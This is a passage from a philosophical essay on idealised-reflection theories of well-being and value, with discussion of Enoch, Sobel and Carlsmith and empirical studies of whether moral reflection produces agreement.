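Lonnie-Plus will presumably recommend clear fluids whether he learns about dehydration from a diagram or a lecture, and whether he hears about the milk first or last. The standard may not rank the scholar's life against the politician's. That seems tolerable for a theory of well-being, because there may be no fact about which of two good lives would be better for Anna. Velleman's and Loeb's objections therefore limit how much this version can decide, but they don't refute it. The objections also apply to the choice of which methods of informing someone are acceptable. If brainwashing by selective repetition is acceptable, hardly any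 verdict will hold under every acceptable method. The theorist gets more verdicts as she excludes more methods, but she will need a reason for each exclusion.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist recommends a larger change. Suppose that Anna would prefer the scholar's life if she led it, and the politician's life if she led that one. If her preferences between the two lives determine which is better for her, and both sets of preferences count, each life is better for her than the other. Bykvist concludes that we should stop using preferences between lives in this way and instead judge how good a life is for someone by how she feels about it while leading it.

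On this view, no single mind has to know both lives from the inside, so the objection about incompatible experiences is much weaker. We would still need to compare how strongly Anna favours her life as a scholar with how strongly she would favour her life as a politician. The view also has trouble with a woman whose upbringing taught her to expect very little, and who may feel content as somebody's unpaid servant. A better-informed version of her might have objected on her behalf, which is part of the reason for wanting an adviser, but if only her feelings while leading the life count, her contentment is hard to challenge.

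### Why should Anna listen?

These changes don't settle whether the adviser has any authority over the person she advises. A fully informed Anna would know what heroin feels like. If that left her craving it, and she wanted the actual Anna to have some, the actual Anna would be wise to ignore her. Railton could reply that a craving distorts the adviser's judgement, but he would have to add another condition to exclude it, because the craving came from accurate information and involves no mistake about means.

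Sobel raised a different problem. After so much knowledge and experience, the adviser might regard Anna's ordinary life much as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Anna would be better off dead. On Railton's account, the adviser considers what she would want if she were about to find herself in Anna's position. This gives her a reason to take Anna's circumstances seriously, since she would have to live in them, but it may also make her despair at the prospect.

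Rosati's objection is more general than either of these cases. Anna has good reason to trust a friend who knows more than she does, because the friend cares about her and shares enough of her outlook to understand what she needs. An adviser who developed from Anna won't necessarily do either. Information and experience may change a person's character so much that she no longer cares about what she once did. The adviser was supposed to be better than the ideal observer because her motives started out as Anna's, but Anna may not recognise them by the end.

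One response is to make the adviser more like the actual person. Rosati herself suggested in 1996 that the ideal conditions should produce results the actual person would care about when thinking calmly in ordinary circumstances. Anna might readily trust a version of herself who has slept well, read the contract and talked to some people who have done the job. This standard avoids the problems in the heroin and despair cases without changing Lonnie's advice. But someone who grew up in a closed sect may care only about what she would want after more prayer and fewer outside books, and an adviser idealised in that way won't correct much.

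Lewis's account seems to do better here, because someone who wants to know whether a thing is valuable can do the imagining herself instead of taking a stranger's word for it. But he requires *full* acquaintance. For the woman from the sect, that may mean spending years among people her elders taught her to despise, and by then her old friends may say she is no longer the person who asked.

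## What could justify choosing one idealisation over another?

Each repair to the ideal adviser left the theorist to choose how much the adviser should know, which ways of informing her are acceptable, or how much she may come to differ from the person she advises. On the constitutive reading, the theorist must justify that choice without appealing to independent values.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that defenders of idealised-reflection standards have no justification for the idealisation. They can't give what he calls the "natural answer", that good conditions help a judge to track the facts, because they hold that idealised reflection determines what the facts about value are. He compares this with cleaning a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show, whatever the watch says.

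Sobel sets out three other answers that Enoch considered. The first is that idealising gives the right verdicts, for instance that the man in Williams's example shouldn't drink the petrol. Enoch was willing to suppose that idealised theories get every case right. But many theories could agree about all the cases, so he thought a theory needs something more in its favour. He suspected that theorists start with actual desires, notice bad verdicts and add conditions until those verdicts go away.

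The second answer, from Lewis, appeals to our existing practice. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch accepted that we do this, but thought the best explanation was that we believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining things fully helps us detect values that are already there. If he is right, our practice fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one.

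The third answer is revisionary. A theorist can admit that ordinary thinking about value assumes independent facts, and offer a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible without assuming them. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't refute this. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly this spirit. But the revisionary answer doesn't settle which parts of the practice to keep. Ordinary practice includes imagining options vividly before deciding, but it also includes praying, sleeping on it and asking family for advice.

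### Getting the option clearly in view

Sobel's defence of idealisation starts with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a lingering taste, such as toothpaste, affects the first spoonful. They can do all this without any view on which flavour she ought to prefer. They are trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and what a flavour is like doesn't depend on whether she wants it.

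He thinks idealised theories of well-being do the same for larger choices. If Anna wants to move to an island because she imagines long quiet evenings, but they would in fact be full of generators and quarrelling neighbours, then in a sense she wants the life she falsely imagines rather than life on that island. A desire she would keep after an accurate forecast is more truly a desire for its object. On a theory that bases her good on her desires, this is a reason to give such desires special authority, and it doesn't assume that island life is good or bad independently of what she wants.

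Sobel also rejects Enoch's suggestion that the theorists began by patching up actual desires. On Enoch's account, they started there because they wanted a person's good to engage her as she is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from a good meal because she had to ask the locals where to find it. People also reject many of their own actual desires, like the addict's desire for his next dose. So actual desires have no better claim than informed ones to connect people with their good.

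*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's rejoinder, starts by observing that these theorists rarely let all our actual responses count. That seems right, and it spreads the burden of justification more evenly. Anyone who counts only some responses needs a reason, including someone who counts only actual desires.

Sobel's reason is good, but it justifies only conditions that make the forecast more accurate. A man may know exactly what his rival's humiliation would be like and still want to see it. A theorist who also wants the adviser to be calm, consistent or free of spite needs a separate argument for each condition. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this defence to the extent that it can't produce an accurate forecast, and in 1994 he had doubted that it could.

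The ice-cream test also works well because the taster has already decided that she wants a flavour she will enjoy. Anna can learn from an accurate forecast what the scholar's life and the politician's are like, but she may still be unsure whether to care more about understanding things or about changing them.

### Idealisation as part of valuing

Dorsey argues that both Enoch and his opponents overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism requires idealising, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Kelley, in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, describes Dorsey's favoured account of valuing, on which a person values a thing if and only if, and because, she would believe under the proper conditions that it is good for her.

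This view makes idealisation part of what it is to value something. Suppose Anna comes home from a night shift and says she doesn't care about her garden. We can say that she does value the garden and is too tired to see it, without supposing that some improved Anna has better values than hers. A theory that bases her good on her values has an obvious use for the proper conditions, because they help us find out what she values.

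This is a better answer to Enoch than an appeal to plausible verdicts, but it justifies only mild conditions. A night's sleep may reveal what Anna already values, whereas twenty years in a convent would probably give her new values. To sort the many cases in between, the theorist still has to say which conditions are proper. Kelley raises a different difficulty, about people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. If someone still believed this under the proper conditions, Dorsey's account would imply that nothing could benefit or harm her, but breaking her leg would presumably still harm her.

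### One procedure for everybody

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess had long been the constitutive reading, asked in 2021 how its defenders could choose an idealisation procedure. They could specify it without mentioning the person's attitudes, base the choice on her actual attitudes, or base it on her idealised ones.

Choosing an idealisation would be easier if we could look up someone's values. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its design reserved for goals. They could make the robot much cleverer and then check that the goal was the same. But they could read its values without idealising it. People have no such part, only a mix of desires, habits and judgements. We can't choose an idealisation by requiring it to leave their values unchanged if their values are whatever the idealisation produces.

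For the first option, full information looks like the best candidate, because it seems to favour nobody and leaves a person with no further facts to learn. But Carlsmith points out that no human being could hold all that information. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns among tiny mirror-like machines that compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

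Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same changes. He doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe can't see, or has turned into an alien who started out as Joe. On the evidential reading, one of these could be true even if Joe could never find out which, but on the constitutive reading, it isn't clear what would make either true.

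More ordinary changes raise the same question. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. She now thinks that reading it would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. A test that excluded influences that would work whatever their message, as a hypnotist's might, would not exclude the novel, because it persuades people by its content. The test would also exclude many attachments that nobody wants to remove, since people who love their home town would mostly have loved another one if they had grown up there.

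Carlsmith adds that we don't take full information seriously as a standard for every creature. Someone could presumably build up an ant, step by step, into a being that knew everything, but we wouldn't consult that being about what is good for the ant. If we would consult galaxy Joe about what is good for Joe, we need to explain how the two cases differ.

Even if we should listen to galaxy Joe, his information may not help him decide. Suppose Joe cares about both honesty and kindness, and nothing he knows settles how to weigh them. If knowing some of the facts can't settle this, it's hard to see why knowing all of them would. A theorist could add rules for weighing, such as preferring simpler principles because simplicity has served scientists well. But if it has, that is because the truths they were looking for were often simple. If there are no independent values, we have no similar reason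 to prefer simplicity in ethics. Carlsmith also asks why we should trust a cool hour rather than a hot one.

The first option therefore leads to one side of the dilemma or the other, depending on how much the theorist builds into the standard. With information alone, the standard may leave conflicts like Joe's unresolved, and so be empty on those questions. If the theorist adds coolness, simplicity or empathy, someone who prefers passion, fidelity to particular cases or toughness can reject the addition without getting any fact wrong, so the standard is parochial.

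### Letting the person choose

If the world doesn't settle which procedure is right, perhaps Anna's own views do. On this second option, the right amount of empathy or simplicity is whatever she thinks is right. Williams defended one condition, that her factual beliefs be corrected, in this way. Sobel quotes his claim that any rational deliberator already has "a general interest in being factually informed", so correcting Anna's beliefs gives her something she wants.

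That may be true of most people most of the time, but Carlsmith describes someone who has little interest in the truth and would use any opportunity to close off further inquiry. The woman from the closed sect may be like this. If her attitudes determine the procedure, it will protect the beliefs we hoped it would correct, but if we insist that she be informed anyway, her attitudes no longer determine the procedure.

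People who want to reflect are often torn about how to do it. Someone might trust her gut one day and her principles the next. She can't decide between them by reflecting in the best way, because she doesn't know which way is best. Similarly, a committee that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule.

If she does have firm views about reflection, we can still ask why those views should overrule the other things she cares about. Suppose she values consistency and loves her brother, and her favoured method would make her more consistent by removing her special concern for him. She might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. On the second option she can't be right, because her present views about methods determine the result and nothing else she believes or cares about can correct them.

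This standard is empty where Anna's views about reflection conflict, and parochial where they are firm, since other people can reject her method without error. Being parochial is not a problem for a theory of what is good for Anna, because such a theory makes no claim on anyone else. But even Anna may have good reason, given her own views, to reject the result.

### Letting the improved person choose

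An obvious reply is that Anna wouldn't want that method if she thought about it properly. This is Carlsmith's third option, on which her idealised attitudes choose the procedure. But we need a procedure to reach her idealised attitudes. If the first procedure is right because she would choose it after undergoing a second, we have to ask what makes the second one right, and appealing to a third raises the same question.

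The theorist could stop the regress by looking for a procedure that someone would choose after undergoing it. But too many procedures pass this test. If a brainwasher made Anna care only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful to him, because she would believe he had shown her what matters. Reading the altruist's novel also passes, and avoiding it may pass too.

Another possibility is to declare that a particular procedure needs no further approval. Suppose the theorist says that what is valuable for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or somebody to check the checkers. The procedure's result is supposed to make something valuable, so if a better procedure would have given a different result, it's hard to see why this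 one has the authority. This differs from the ordinary worry that we might run out of time or never be certain, because someone looking for independent values can use a limited method and admit that it might get them wrong.

The self-approving procedures select too many values to be useful, and the unending regress never selects any, so both are empty. Stopping at a thousand years gives definite content, but the theorist's choice of that stopping point is arbitrary.

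### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks idealising can still be useful. One could hope that the different procedures would agree in the end. If they don't, one can tolerate some vagueness, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Probably few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else.

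Carlsmith denies that any ideal self has the kind of authority that realists give to independent values. A friend of his was upset to think that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject Voldemort. What someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. This puts Carlsmith closer to existentialism than to realism, because he thinks people partly create their values through the choices they make, both during reflection and at the end of it.

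He still finds ideal selves useful as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He would trust a vast civilisation of ghosts less as it became harder for him to understand.

This ends the regress, because no further procedure determines whether the choice is correct. It also gives up much of the idealisation's purpose, which was to allow for people being wrong about what is valuable. If the woman from the sect hears about the world outside and decides to stop listening to it, Carlsmith can call this a mistake only by pointing to something else she cares about. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary, but observes that they differ from picking one of two identical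 tins of soup, because the person isn't indifferent.

### The same steps in a different order

A cautious theorist might try to avoid galaxy Joe by taking small steps, each of which looks like an improvement to the person who is about to take it. Small steps can still lead to different places, as the woman who promised to keep her dying friend's letters private may discover. Suppose she holds three claims, with these degrees of confidence:

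- **A:** Publishing the letters would make nobody worse off (0.9).
- **B:** An act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off (0.6).
- **C:** Publishing the letters would be wrong (0.55).

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three, so if we treat the figures as probabilities, they can't coherently add up to more than 2. They add up to 2.05, so she needs to change something.

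She can improve her thinking in two ways. In the *consistency* step, she permanently drops whichever of the three conflicting claims she is least confident in. In the *acquaintance* step, she vividly imagines the case, including her friend's face as she made the promise, which raises her confidence in C by 0.1 if she still holds C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
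| **Consistency first** | 0.9 | 0.6 | dropped |
| then acquaintance | 0.9 | 0.6 | dropped |
| **Acquaintance first** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| then consistency | 0.9 | dropped | 0.65 |

If she starts with consistency, she drops C, and imagining her friend's face can't bring it back. She concludes that she may publish. If she starts with acquaintance, C overtakes B, so she drops B and concludes that publishing would be wrong. She begins with the same attitudes and takes the same two steps in both cases, but the order matters because the boost of 0.1 is larger than the gap of 0.05 between B and C. With a boost of 0.04, she would drop C either way.

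Sobel's defence of accurate forecasts gives some support to having her imagine the case before she drops anything, since it's rash to give up a claim for good before getting the case clearly in view. But if she also pictured a biographer whose life's work depends on the letters, her confidence in B might rise instead. The theorist would have to say which cases she imagines before the consistency step, because she would favour C after imagining many betrayed friends and B after imagining many disappointed biographers.

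Another repair is to let her restore a claim she has dropped. If she drops C first but keeps it available, acquaintance can still raise it to 0.65, and she can then restore it and drop B. Both orders now lead to the same result, so in this example the trouble came from dropping a claim for good. The repair works as long as each experience adds a fixed amount whenever it comes. If thinking about her friend first leaves her less moved by the biographer, and vice versa, the order will matter again.

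She could also accept only what survives in both orders. That leaves her with A, the claim that publication would make nobody worse off. A is faithful to her starting attitudes and doesn't depend on the order, but it doesn't settle whether she should publish, which is what she wanted to know.

On the constitutive reading, the theorist can't justify preferring one order by saying that it more often leads people to the truth about such cases. If she says that principles should discipline our feelings, or that feelings should test our principles, she relies on a view that the other side could reject.

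### A theorem about refining one's values

Decision theorists have long known that, under certain conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result about values. Under their assumptions, an agent should expect to do better if, before acting, she distinguishes two more specific ways of carrying out one of her best current options.

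Suppose the woman values publishing the letters at 10 and keeping them private at 8. She then notices that she could publish them in full or leave out the most intimate passages. She thinks there is an even chance that both versions will turn out to be worth 10, and an even chance that one will be worth 14 and the other 6. If she publishes without thinking about it, she is equally likely to end up with either version, so publishing is worth 10 on average. If she thinks first, she can choose the better version, which raises her expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.

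The general argument is just as short. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the values she will give the two versions after thinking about them, and *q* for the probability that she would have ended up with the first. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater if they differ and both have some weight. So the expected value of the better version is greater than the expected value of the mixture:

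> E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂]

London and Mohseni need several assumptions to turn this into a reason to reflect. She must give each version some probability, think they might differ in value, and be able to reflect without using up anything she values. They also assume a *reflection principle*, which says that the value she gives the option now equals the average value she expects to give it after refining it, so she can't already expect further thought to make publishing look better or worse overall.

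London and Mohseni extend the result to conflicts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They seem to be competing for it until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the zest. A person torn between two of her own values may likewise find a version of an option that does better on both, so she doesn't need to weigh them against each other. London and Mohseni show only that this has some chance of happening, provided she hasn't ruled it out.

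They also give a rule for stopping. If each round of thinking has the same cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue while the expected gain is at least as large as the cost. In the example she expects to gain 2, so she shouldn't do the thinking if it would cost her 3. This is sensible advice for a person with a decision to make, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about where to stop. He was asking about an ideal standard, and an imaginary adviser can always think for longer at no cost.

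The result also leaves other parts of the harder question about idealisation open. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and model only changes that come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". The woman who decides to leave out the intimate passages is making this kind of change, but the altruist who reads the novel probably isn't. The altruist also violates the reflection principle, since she knows that she will care less about other people after reading it. The theorem doesn't establish whether she should trust the person she would be by then.

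London and Mohseni model complete refinement as an agent who has evaluated every possible version of every option, which assumes there is a complete set of valuations to reach. Carlsmith doubts that people's tangled attitudes determine one. London and Mohseni also compare refining with acting at once, but don't compare different ways of refining. If the woman could think the matter through in two ways that both satisfied their assumptions, they would advise her to use either one before acting, even if one would lead her to publish the letters and the other to burn them.

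## Do people who reflect come to agree?

Carlsmith mentioned the hope that different ways of reflecting would eventually lead to the same values. That hope is partly about psychology, so experiments can bear on it. If people from very different backgrounds reached the same values through reflection, it would be harder to call those values parochial, because few people would still reject them after careful thought. The values could still be parochial, since people can share a bias, and Williams thought that why people agree matters more than the fact that they agree. But if reflection leaves people as divided as before, defenders of idealised-reflection standards can't answer the charge of parochialism by pointing to agreement.

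Most of the relevant experiments measure whether reflection changes the average judgement, which is a different question from whether people come to agree. Suppose Anna rates an act 2 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and Ben rates it 6. If reflection moves each rating up by one, the average rises but they are still four points apart. If it moves both ratings to 4, they agree and the average stays at 4.

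### Trained philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers seem a good group to start with, because they have more practice at this kind of reflection than almost anyone. Early experiments found that irrelevant factors influence lay people's judgements about philosophical cases, and some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense".

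In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers read familiar moral cases affects their judgements. In the *Switch* case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the *Push* case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Many people think pushing is worse. The Doctrine of the Double Effect would justify this view, because it holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups of non-philosophers. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 62% went on to endorse the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

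In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

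Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average if they read it first and 4.2 if they read it second, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations is fairly large for such a small change in procedure. Order also affected how many participants rated the two cases the same. Some participants read a Drop case instead of Push, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

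| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, because there were only 99 of them and the difference between the two groups of philosophers was not statistically significant. But there was no sign that expertise helped, and philosophers who said they already had stable views on these cases did no better.

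The order probably matters because people who have just condemned pushing someone adjust their rating of Switch to match, while people who start with Switch feel less pressure to excuse pushing. If so, the effect comes partly from a wish to be consistent, much as it did for the woman deciding whether to publish her friend's letters.

Participants told to reflect rated Push and Drop more harshly, and 39% of them gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the rest. But the order of the cases affected them just as much, so reflection changed some judgements without making them depend any less on where people had started.

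Wording also affected participants' choices. They chose between saving some disaster victims for certain and a gamble that might save all or none of them. When the options were stated in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when equivalent options were stated in terms of lives saved. Reflection didn't reduce this difference either. Both descriptions were accurate, like the surgeon's two statistics about an operation, so a procedure that only corrects false beliefs would have nothing to correct.

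These results compare groups, so they don't show that any particular philosopher would reverse her view, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the best known writers on these cases would. The earlier effect on the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not reappear, as 59% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists for five well-known biases and found that they showed some of them, though in some cases they were slightly less biased than lay people.

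### Which way does reflection push?

A theorist might accept that reflection is fallible but still expect it to lead people towards agreement. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that careful reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgements, while quick emotional reactions produce judgements that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. If he is right, more reflection might lead people to agree on utilitarianism.

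Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene reported two experiments in support of this in 2012. In the first, people judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save several. Some first worked through three puzzles meant to make them more reflective, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the results of the original experiment. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, those who did the puzzles first averaged 3.77 and the others 3.25, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in a sample of about ninety.

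The second experiment is closer to what philosophers mean by reflection, because it gave people an argument to think about. They read about consenting adult siblings who have sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to think.

Neither result has held up well. Pereira describes two attempts to repeat the first experiment that found no significant difference, one with about three hundred people, and a successful attempt by Paxton and colleagues that used a different dilemma. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts, both as failures. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 347 and 717 Czech students. In both, two minutes of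 thinking time made no difference to how much the strength of the argument mattered. In the larger one, the strong argument had a very small effect whether or not people had time to think.

Other studies conflict on which way reflection moves people's judgements. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports an experiment in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral rules, which Greene's theory would not lead us to expect. It also notes that time pressure has made people less utilitarian in some studies and more so in others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, concludes that the evidence for a link between reflection and utilitarian judgement is much less consistent than researchers' selective citations suggest.

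There is better evidence about what reflective *people* think. Those who do well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several. But Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, note that most studies asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible, whereas utilitarians think you should make it. When Edward Royzman and colleagues separated the two questions in 2015, people with higher scores were more likely to judge the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but not more likely to judge it required (−0.03 and −0.13). Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people are simply more lenient. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people also judged minor wrongs less harshly, although those cases required no subtle weighing of reasons.

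These are correlations, so they don't show that reflection makes anyone lenient. If it did, reflective people might come to agree mainly about what to tolerate. They could all accept that the scholar and the politician may live as they please and still disagree about which life is better.

### Slowing down and thinking it over

One reply to such experiments is that solving a few puzzles doesn't amount to reflection. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of getting people to think harder, in five experiments with more than 1,800 participants. They made some people wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the "right" answer, told others they would have to explain their answers, and had another group solve a mathematical puzzle first.

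In one of the cases, none of which was about morality, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago, and participants said whether she knows the time. Most philosophers say she doesn't, but lay people are divided. The researchers wanted to know whether reflection would bring lay people closer to the philosophers' answer.

Encouraging people to reflect hardly ever changed their answers. Across 18 comparisons with a control group, the only clear effect was that people who expected a bonus for the right answer were *more* likely to say that the woman knows the time. People who answered slowly, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, answered much like everyone else. The experiments could easily have missed small effects, and people may respond differently to arguments about cruelty than to a puzzle about a clock. But the results count against the idea that people disagree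 about such cases only because they answer too quickly.

Kneer and colleagues call this kind of reflection "thin" because it involves only attention and effort. They contrast it with "thicker" kinds, such as the dialogue that the philosopher Antti Kauppinen says careful judgement requires. In such a dialogue, someone varies the examples and draws out what a person's answers imply. Kneer and colleagues' experiments don't test this kind of reflection.

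### A weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed a procedure that comes closer to Kauppinen's idea, the *deliberative poll*. A random sample of people take a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and then take the same survey again. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

The best known recent example is *America in One Room*, in which more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. The share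 of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about four in five to about two in five. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes, and each party's supporters felt more warmly towards the other's.

These changes are much larger than any in the laboratory experiments, and they did bring people's views closer together. The follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that a year later participants differed from the control group in how they voted and how engaged they were with politics. But someone can stay interested in politics after drifting back to her old opinions, so this doesn't show that the agreement lasted.

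It's also hard to tell how much of the agreement was about values. A Republican who learns what mass deportation would cost may change his mind about the policy while caring about the same things as before, just as Williams's petrol drinker changes his mind about drinking when he learns what is in the bottle. The weekend also combined new information with friendly contact between people who rarely meet, and either could have produced most of the agreement. If the friendly contact did, people may have moved towards the middle because they liked each other, which isn't obviously an improvement in their thinking.

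The organisers also had to decide which arguments to include in the briefing materials and what counted as balance. They could do this fairly by asking experts from both parties, because the participants already shared a country and a sense of which positions were worth discussing. The materials didn't have to include arguments for abolishing private property or for government by priests.

### Decades of reflection

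Philosophers have had much longer than a weekend to reflect, often most of their working lives. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their views on a hundred questions, and 1,785 replied. On the general theory of ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences) and 31% consequentialism. Some respondents chose more than one.

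Philosophers agreed more about cases. For Switch, 63% would divert the vehicle and 13% would not. For a version of Push, 22% would push and 56% would not. So philosophers can reach the same verdict while disagreeing about what makes it correct. This somewhat helps a theorist who only needs verdicts, although the experiments on order suggest that the verdicts are not very firm.

The survey probably makes philosophers look more divided than they are. They rarely ask each other whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, because nobody would write a paper on it, and the profession rewards people for defending new positions. But the survey may also miss some disagreement, since most of the respondents worked in similar universities and had read many of the same books. This makes their disagreement stronger evidence than their agreement, because long reflection has not produced a common ethical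 theory even among people whose education should have made agreement easier.

### Agreement across cultures

Some agreement extends well beyond philosophy departments. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push someone in front of it, although their willingness varied a good deal. The participants were visitors to a website, so they may have had more in common with each other than with other people in their own countries.

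Knobe (2021) argues that studies of this sort show that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations. Stich and Machery reply that he overlooks a large body of evidence for cultural differences. Even if Knobe is right, the agreement he describes is in people's first reactions. It suggests that some starting attitudes are widely shared, perhaps because of human nature, and a theorist could build on that. It doesn't show that reflection would lead people to agree where their first reactions differ.

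### From ordinary reflection to ideal reflection

An ideal reflector would have more than 98 seconds, would know about order effects and could guard against them. So a defender can fairly reply that these experiments don't refute her theory, because they show only how far ordinary people fall short of the ideal. But she can't then treat agreement after a weekend in Dallas as evidence of what ideal reflectors would think, unless she also counts the cases in which reflection made no difference.

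A defender of idealised reflection has to explain how it differs from the reflection people actually do. She might define it as reflection that order and wording don't influence. Kneer and colleagues object to a similar move in the debate about intuitions, which they call a "stipulation" problem: a philosopher can't show that reflective judgements are free of some distortion by refusing to call distorted judgements reflective. The definition also doesn't determine which values a person would reach, since there may be many sets of values she could hold steadily whatever order she considered the cases in.

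In a more informative experiment, researchers would recruit people from several cultures who disagree about what to value even when they agree on the facts. They would take the participants through the same material in different orders over months, and measure how far apart their values were before and after. If the participants' values moved closer together whatever the order, that would be some evidence for Carlsmith's hope. But the researchers would still have to choose the material, and a participant who ended up in the minority could reasonably question that choice.

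## Can rational agency itself supply the content?

People don't have to reach agreement about a norm if everyone who deliberates already accepts it. In *The Magic of Constitutivism*, Michael Smith defines *constitutivism* as the view that we can derive a substantive account of reasons for action from abstract premises about action and agency. If that is possible, a theorist could build her idealisation procedure on norms that every agent accepts by being an agent. The procedure would have content without being parochial, because anyone in a position to reject those norms would be an agent and so would already accept them.

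Constitutivism would suit the constitutive reading of idealised-reflection standards well, because it promises norms that nobody can reject without error and doesn't need independent values. Enoch, one of its main critics, calls it a natural and attractive thought for much this reason in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*. But Smith observes that constitutivists disagree about which reasons follow. Some expect a Kantian account, and others expect reasons to depend on pleasure or desire satisfaction. This disagreement suggests that our commitments are hard to infer from the mere fact that we act, but it doesn't refute the view, because people can have commitments they haven't noticed.

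### From needing freedom to having rights

Alan Gewirth gave one of the best-known arguments of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Williams sets out a simpler argument in the fourth chapter of his own book. He thinks it is similar to Gewirth's and fails for the same general reasons.

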